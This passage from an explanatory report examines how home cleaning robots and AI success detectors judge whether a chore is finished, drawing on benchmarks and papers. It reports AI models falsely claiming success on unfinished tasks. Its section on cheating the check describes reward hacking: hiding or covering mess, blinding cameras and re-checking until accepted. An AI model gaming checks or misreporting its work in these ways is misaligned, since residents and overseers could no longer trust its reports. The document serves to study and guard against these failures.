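An open question works best for things people can easily put into words, such as "never touch the jigsaw", and less well for dirt. Abby, from Abarashi's interviews, clearly had a limit beyond which her counter was "too crowded", but that phrase wouldn't tell a robot where that limit was. Many people may be unable to describe their standard until they see a result that falls short of it. Direct studies of this for household cleaning are hard to find, so the case for photographs and reviews rests mostly on the fact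 that words like "clean" are vague.

If the robot shows people photographs and asks which counter looks better, nearly everyone will choose the cleaner one, so the robot learns nothing about where they would stop. The question has to include what the extra cleaning would require, such as another ten minutes.

Photographs also let the robot find the resident's threshold quickly. Suppose the robot has seven pictures of the same counter, from dirtiest to cleanest, and asks whether the middle one is good enough. If the resident says yes, it next asks about a dirtier picture, and if no, about a cleaner one. Three yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2³ = 8 possibilities, which is enough to find the dirtiest acceptable picture or establish that none is acceptable. With a penalty of 1 per question, asking three would not be worthwhile for the single wipe in the earlier example, where the answer was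 worth at most 1.6. Spread over ten visits, the penalty would be 0.3 a visit.

This method needs an alternative for residents who can't see the pictures. A blind resident could run a hand over the counter at two stages of cleaning and say which is good enough. Touch might be better for sighted people too, since a photograph won't show whether a surface is sticky.

If the robot proposes a stopping point, people can answer with less effort than if it asks an open question, but they may be pushed towards whatever it suggests. A "no" could also mean either that the counter is still too dirty or that the robot should have stopped ten minutes ago. Asking whether it has cleaned too little or too much also helps to correct the bias towards over-cleaning that complaints create.

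When the resident reviews the finished work, they can look at the real counter in their own light and touch it. *HODAgent* (2026), a system for humanoid robots, instead uses an AI model to check the evidence against the original request once the planned steps are over. The model can accept the result, report an obstacle or set one more task, and the robot then reports back to the user. This check may catch a forgotten plate, but the model can't discover the resident's threshold for "done" if nobody has told it. The robot still needs the resident's opinion, at least on the first few visits, and silence is weak evidence that they were satisfied.

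### Before, during or after the chore

The best time to ask depends on which part of the standard is missing. The robot has to ask about protected conditions before it starts, because a review afterwards can't recover a letter it has thrown away. The AM-BENCH results suggest that agents are unlikely to think of these questions themselves, so a home robot could have a fixed question for its first visit, such as "Is there anything in here I should leave alone?"

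The robot should also settle the scope early if a mistake would waste a lot of time. Cleaning the oven, for example, could add an hour to the visit. Questions about where things go can often wait until the robot has found everything that is out of place, so that it can ask about the pan, the jigsaw and the post in one message. Questions about the threshold can usually wait until after the first cleaning, when the person can look at the result, unless hygiene is at stake.

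Asking several questions at once probably bothers the resident less, because it interrupts them only once. How much it helps is uncertain, since most of the tests described here used simulated users or scripted replies, which can't show how annoying a fifth question is or whether people start to answer carelessly.

Some questions only come up during the work. *Cleanly-DINO* (2026) describes a robot that wipes wherever its camera suggests more work is needed. In the tests, it stopped at a fixed cleanliness score or after a set number of actions. The paper points out that when wiping no longer makes a difference, the job may be finished or the robot may be unable to finish it. With the wine ring on the marble, the robot might wipe until nothing changes and still see a mark. It could then tell the resident that a damp cloth won't remove the rest and that the only stronger cleaner in the cupboard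 could damage the stone. The resident may accept the mark or prefer to call a professional.

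## How can a robot tell whether the standard has been met?

A robot can check some parts of a completion standard well, such as whether a red stain is gone from a white table. Judging a whole chore is much harder, and current AI models often report unfinished work as finished. The completion check is the robot's test of whether the current state meets the completion standard. It can give the wrong answer even when the robot knows exactly what the household wants.

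Robot makers have no official test they can adopt. Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, spent three years evaluating three robots in public places, including one that cleaned parks and one that cleaned pedestrian underpasses. They found no accepted standard for such robots and concluded that a shared procedure for choosing and documenting measurements would work better than one fixed set. Such a procedure would probably work better in a kitchen too, because dirt and tidiness need different measurements.

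### Predicting dirt and sensing what comes off

One way to judge a floor is to predict how dirty each part of it has become. Hess and colleagues did this in *Poisson-Driven Dirt Maps for Efficient Robot Cleaning* (2013). Their method divides the floor into cells and learns from a dirt sensor how fast dirt builds up in each one. It treats the arrival of dirt as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that happen at random but at a steady average rate. If dirt arrives in a cell at rate *λ*, the chance of finding *n* particles there after time *t* is:

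P(*n*) = e^(−*λt*) (*λt*)ⁿ / *n*!

The user chooses how much dirt is acceptable, and the robot plans a route that reduces the dirt on the floor to that level. Such an explicit threshold is rare in household robotics.

Suppose the user accepts up to ten particles per cell, and that a cell by the front door collects six a day on average while a cell under the bed collects one every two days.

| Cell | Days since cleaning | Expected particles | Chance of more than ten |
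|---|---|---|---|
| By the door | 1 | 6 | 4% |
| By the door | 2 | 12 | 65% |
| Under the bed | 10 | 5 | 1% |

The robot should clean by the door every day but can leave the space under the bed for ten days. The map only predicts dirt, so if somebody spilled flour under the bed an hour ago, the robot has to look or drive there to find out.

Other sensors measure the dirt that comes off. Many dishwashers shine a light through the wash water and use the amount that gets through to decide whether to keep washing. Some mopping robots do the same with the water that has rinsed their mops, and mop the floor again if the water is too cloudy.

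Clear water is good evidence that no more dirt is coming off, but not that the dishes are clean. The water can be clear while a plate still has egg baked onto it, because the machine isn't removing the egg. The sensor also gives one reading for the whole load, so it can't identify the dirty plate.

### Counting stain pixels

A camera can measure what remains on the surface. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Push-Wiper*, describe a robot arm that cleans up thick stains such as ketchup and peanut butter. It pushes the stain into a small heap with a sponge, scrapes the sponge clean and takes another picture. The researchers measure the result with a Cleaning Score:

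Cleaning Score = (1 − stain pixels after / stain pixels before) × 100

If a stain covers 5,000 pixels before cleaning and 500 afterwards, the score is 90, but if the robot smears it over 6,000 pixels, the score is −20. A robot that wiped back and forth over the whole area averaged 6 on the more complicated peanut butter stains, and some attempts scored below zero. Push-Wiper averaged 90 across both foods, and a final round of dabbing and wiping raised the average to 99 in a smaller test.

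The robot stops pushing when fewer than 100 stain pixels remain. This limit is absolute, unlike iGibson's rule that a surface is clean once half its dust has gone. A stain that started at 1,000 pixels must reach a score above 90 before the robot stops, and one that started at 10,000 must reach 99 or more. The limit works in the laboratory because the camera always takes its picture from the same position. At half the distance, the same smear would cover about four times as many pixels, so a home robot would need a limit in square centimetres.

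Lu and colleagues find stains by their colour and brightness, then filter out small specks as noise. This method would probably miss a film of clear grease or dried lemonade, and the filter might discard a few crumbs. It can't detect bacteria, so a high score doesn't show that a surface is hygienic. The score can also measure something other than cleanliness. In a test with five black disks, which the sponge couldn't pick up, the researchers awarded 100 if all five ended up in one group, even though they were still on the table.

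### Learning from what a wipe removes

A robot can also learn about a stain by comparing the result of a wipe with what it expected. In *Adaptive Surface Cleaning under Uncertain Cleaning Response*, Li and Holladay (2026) divide a surface into cells and keep two estimates for each: how much dirt is visible, and how strongly it sticks. The robot can't see the second quantity, so it works it out from the effect of each wipe. Their planner assumes that every pass removes the same fraction *α* of the remaining dirt:

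dirt after *k* passes = (1 − *α*)ᵏ × dirt before

The fraction of the remaining dirt that each pass removes depends on how hard the robot presses and how sticky the dirt is. Suppose the robot expects to remove 40% per pass. After two passes it should see 36% of the original dirt, but the camera shows 81%, so each pass removed only 10%. The robot raises its estimate of the stickiness and may then press harder or make more passes.

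The same formula shows why a robot needs a threshold, since the amount of dirt it predicts never reaches zero. If each pass removes 40% of the remaining dirt, it takes six passes to get below 5% of the original amount and ten to get below 1%. At 10% per pass, getting below 5% takes 29 passes. The robot's goal, however, is for every cell to read as clean. It can achieve this in the published simulation because dirt there comes in whole units, which wiping can reduce to zero.

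Li and Holladay assume that the camera measures dirt without error, and they have tested the planner only on a simulated grid. Under that assumption, a robot cleaning marble would mistake an etched ring for a very sticky stain and might press harder.

### Scoring tidiness

Tidiness has no obvious unit, so researchers build scores and compare them with people's opinions. Kee, Oh and colleagues trained a model to score a table's tidiness from images (*Tidiness Score-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search for Visual Tabletop Rearrangement*, 2025). Their planner searches sequences of moves and favours those that lead to higher scores. A robot could stop when no available move would raise the score much.

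Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TidyFlow*, use a score that people can inspect. The researchers work for Roborock, a maker of robot vacuum cleaners. Their score is a weighted average of six measurements of a tabletop:

| Measurement | Share of the score | Agreement with people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness | 27% | 67% |
| Alignment | 18% | 88% |
| Centering | 18% | 50% |
| Orientation | 14% | 83% |
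| Clearance | 14% | 63% |
| Grouping of related objects | 9% | 86% |

The last column shows how often the measurement and a participant in a survey of 47 people picked the same layout as better on that quality, excluding ties. Agreement was no better than chance for centering and among the highest for grouping, yet centering counts twice as much in the score. The researchers set the weights before the survey, so they could probably improve the score by changing them.

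In the test of the overall score, participants ranked six layouts of the same objects by tidiness. The score matched their judgment about which of two layouts was tidier 73% of the time. The correlation between the score's ranking and theirs was 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. The score is useful for choosing between layouts but weak as a test of whether the chore is done, because participants didn't say which layouts they would accept. It also doesn't account for whose table it is. A half-finished jigsaw would probably lower the score, and putting the pieces in a box would raise it.

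### Can a vision-language model judge the result?

A more general approach is to show a vision-language model the instruction and some pictures, then ask whether the robot succeeded. Researchers call a model used this way a success detector. It needs no special formula for each chore, but it makes many mistakes.

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded attempts by robot arms. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model recognised. Guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%.

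Models did well when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but badly when it depended on physical contact, such as whether a part was fully seated in its socket. None scored above 60% on a set of assembly tasks. A home robot could have similar trouble telling whether a tap or fridge door is fully closed.

One set contained 30 failed kitchen tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly accepted 60% of them in one run and 43% in another. In one recording, the robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, leaving the bowl empty, but another model, Gemma 4 31B, described the apple as clearly visible inside it. Navasardyan and colleagues read a sample of Gemma's reasoning and found that it often noticed a doubt and then decided in favour of success, though they didn't measure how common this was. Gemma's reasoning averaged 1,868 characters when it was wrong and 1,464 when it was right, so longer reasoning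 doesn't seem to prevent such errors.

Newer models do better in some conditions. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) tested success detectors on 268 attempts by one model of robot arm. GPT-6 Astra had a balanced accuracy of 93.3% from four pictures per attempt. RoboJev, a smaller model trained for the job, reached 95.2% with more pictures. On recordings from laboratories and robots that were not in its robot training, RoboJev scored only 78.2%, slightly below the 79.4% of the general model it was built from. A new home is also an unfamiliar setting, so the lower figures are the safer guide.

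Even an accurate detector can be misleading if the robot usually fails. Let *r* be the share of chores that the robot really finishes, and suppose the detector is right with probability *s* about both finished and unfinished chores. When it accepts a chore, the chance that the chore is really finished is:

*rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*))

| Detector is right | Robot finishes 40% of chores | Robot finishes 90% of chores |
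|---|---|---|
| 77% of the time | 69% | 97% |
| 93% of the time | 90% | 99% |

The second-placed robot in the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge fully completed about 41% of its attempts. If such a robot used a detector that was 77% accurate to judge whether it had finished, nearly a third of the chores it reported as finished would actually be unfinished.

### Finishing a chore and knowing it

A working robot has to decide during the chore when to stop, unlike a success detector, which judges a recording afterwards. *Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIGIL, a benchmark that separates this decision from the work. Its 1,000 simulated tasks include finding objects, switching things on and checking whether something is open. The agent sees only camera images, receives no signal that an action has worked, and must end with a report on the result. VIGIL gives one score for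 reaching the goal and another for both reaching it and reporting correctly.

Two models, Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B, reached the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of tasks. Doubao also reported correctly in 37.1% of all tasks, but InternVL did so in only 17.4%. InternVL often reached the goal and then kept moving until it ran out of time. A home robot that did this could over-clean.

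Other models made the opposite mistake of reporting success when the task wasn't done. Claude Sonnet 4 did this in 69.9% of tasks, GPT-5.4 in 54.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.6%. Across the ten models studied most closely, between 65% and 88% of these false reports came when the agent had made no progress. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model may misjudge the scene or may report success just to end the task. These models are older than the best available now, so current rates may be lower.

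Training on household recordings helps AI models judge whether a step or a whole request is finished. For *HEIR*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded people asking a robot for help with everyday tasks while a human operator controlled it. They showed moments from these recordings to three small AI models and asked each model whether to continue the current step, switch to the next one or declare the request done. Before training on the recordings, the models chose correctly 33% to 47% of the time, and one chose "continue" almost every time. After training, they chose correctly 63% to 83% of the time.

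This test used recorded moments, so a wrong decision did not affect the next one. The models also received a correct description of what the person wanted and what the robot had already done. When Zhang and colleagues combined their chosen models in a real robot, it completed 5 of 27 requests, as errors in seeing, planning and movement added up.

*HODAgent*, the humanoid system whose final review came up earlier, looks for evidence in later images or the robot's own position readings that an action worked, rather than treating the motor controller's acceptance of a command as proof. On the VIGIL tasks it attempted, its rate of correctly reported successes was 25.5%, compared with 20.1% for the same AI model using the benchmark's standard prompt. That comparison covers the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the review contributed.

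The *HODAgent* tests also show that a good conversation with the user doesn't mean the physical work is done. In 164 simulated service tasks, one judge checked whether the robot had done the physical work and another checked whether it had served the user well. With one of the two AI models tested, the service judge passed 91.5% of episodes, but only 84.8% passed both checks. In the other 6.7% that this judge passed, the robot had not completed the physical task. None of the tasks involved cleaning.

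### How a robot could cheat the check

A robot may also learn to satisfy the check without doing the chore. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, gives the well-known example of a cleaning robot. If the robot earns a reward for not seeing any messes, it could turn off its cameras or cover a mess with something it can't see through. If it earns a reward for each mess it cleans up, it could make new messes to clean.

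The problem is that the check measures the messes the robot sees, which depend on two things:

messes seen = messes present × share of them in view

A robot that checks its work by counting the mess it sees can bring that count to zero by removing the mess, as the household wants, or by seeing less of it, which is often easier. With ten crumbs on the counter, it can wipe up all ten or turn its camera to the wall.

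This doesn't require a wish to deceive. A robot that learns by trial and error repeats whatever earned a high score, and a planner that searches for the highest score may find the same shortcut. Push-Wiper's Cleaning Score would reach 100 if a robot put a placemat over the ketchup. A tidiness score might rise if the robot swept everything on the table, including the post, into a drawer.

Checking again can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot can't finish the kitchen, but the detector wrongly accepts it as finished 23% of the time. If the errors are independent, a robot that keeps checking until it gets a yes has a 73% chance (1 − 0.77⁵) of wrongly stopping within five checks. The robot should therefore count the rejections as well as the final acceptance, and check again only after doing more work or getting a better view.

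Researchers can make a milder version of this mistake. Qian and colleagues used their tidiness score to choose the layouts that TidyFlow learned from, then used the same score to compare TidyFlow with other methods. TidyFlow came first, as one would expect. The survey of 47 people is stronger evidence about the score itself, because the participants' opinions did not depend on it.

### Comparing before and after

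The simplest protection is to photograph the room from the same positions before and after the chore and compare the pictures. If a placemat appears where the stain was, the robot or a person can look underneath. The earlier pictures also record the protected conditions, such as the jigsaw on the table. Pictures taken during the work also help. On recordings from unfamiliar laboratories, RoboJev's score for ranking successes above failures fell from 0.89 to 0.78 when Chen gave it only the final picture. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

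Looking closely at the right place also helps. Navasardyan and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash mark the part of the picture needed to answer the question, then judge a version cropped to that area. The model's balanced accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points. In a kitchen, the robot could take close-ups of the sink and chopping board instead of relying on one wide view.

More pictures don't help if the model misreads them. In one FailBench recording, some grapes seem to be in the robot's gripper when viewed from one camera, but two other cameras show them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and still judged the attempt a success. Photographs also don't show what the robot has moved out of sight, so the comparison should include a list of objects that have disappeared since the start.

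### Using a separate judge

A second safeguard is to have something other than the robot's planner decide whether the work is finished. Navasardyan and colleagues mention that language models that grade text tend to favour their own output, and a model that planned a cleaning job might similarly overrate the result.

A different AI model provides only a partly independent check. In FailBench, a vote among the best three models scored 78%, compared with 76% for the best one alone, and cost about three times as much, even though any two models shared on average only 28% of their combined errors. Models can also learn each other's mistakes in training. RoboJev was trained partly on labels written by GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so its agreement with them is weaker evidence than it seems.

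Taking a different kind of measurement may be more useful than judging the same picture again. The robot could wipe part of the counter with a clean white cloth and photograph the cloth, which might reveal grease that the first photo didn't show. A force sensor could confirm that a fridge door is shut. Neither method would detect bacteria, so after raw chicken has been on the counter, the robot should follow a fixed cleaning procedure rather than rely on how the surface looks.

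Amodei and colleagues also suggest tripwires, which are opportunities to cheat that the designers plant and monitor. For example, a manufacturer could scatter crumbs beside a loose rug in a test kitchen, let the robot clean, and then look under the rug. This can catch a robot that hides dirt, but only if it does so in a way the designers thought to test.

### Reporting what is left undone

The available evidence doesn't always show whether a chore is finished. A person who labelled 200 robot recordings for Chen found 65 too ambiguous to call a success or a failure. A completion check therefore needs a "can't tell" answer as well as "finished" and "not finished".

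The robot can explain this uncertainty in a completion report, a short account of what it did, what it checked and what remains. For the kitchen with the wine-stained marble, the report might read: "The plates are washed and the counter is wiped. A faint ring remains on the marble, and I stopped because a stronger cleaner could damage it. I couldn't see behind the toaster. I left the jigsaw and the post where they were." The resident can then decide what to do about the ring and look behind the toaster without inspecting the whole kitchen.

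The robot's report is only useful if it is true, and the VIGIL results show that models often get even a one-word report wrong. The software should therefore base each statement on a recorded check, not on the list of planned steps. For example, it should report that the counter is wiped only if it has a picture of the counter taken after the last wipe. Otherwise, it should report the counter as unchecked. Residents would stop reading a long list of trivial doubts, so the report should start with anything that could cause harm or that only the resident can decide, and leave out details such as a crumb that the household's standard allows.
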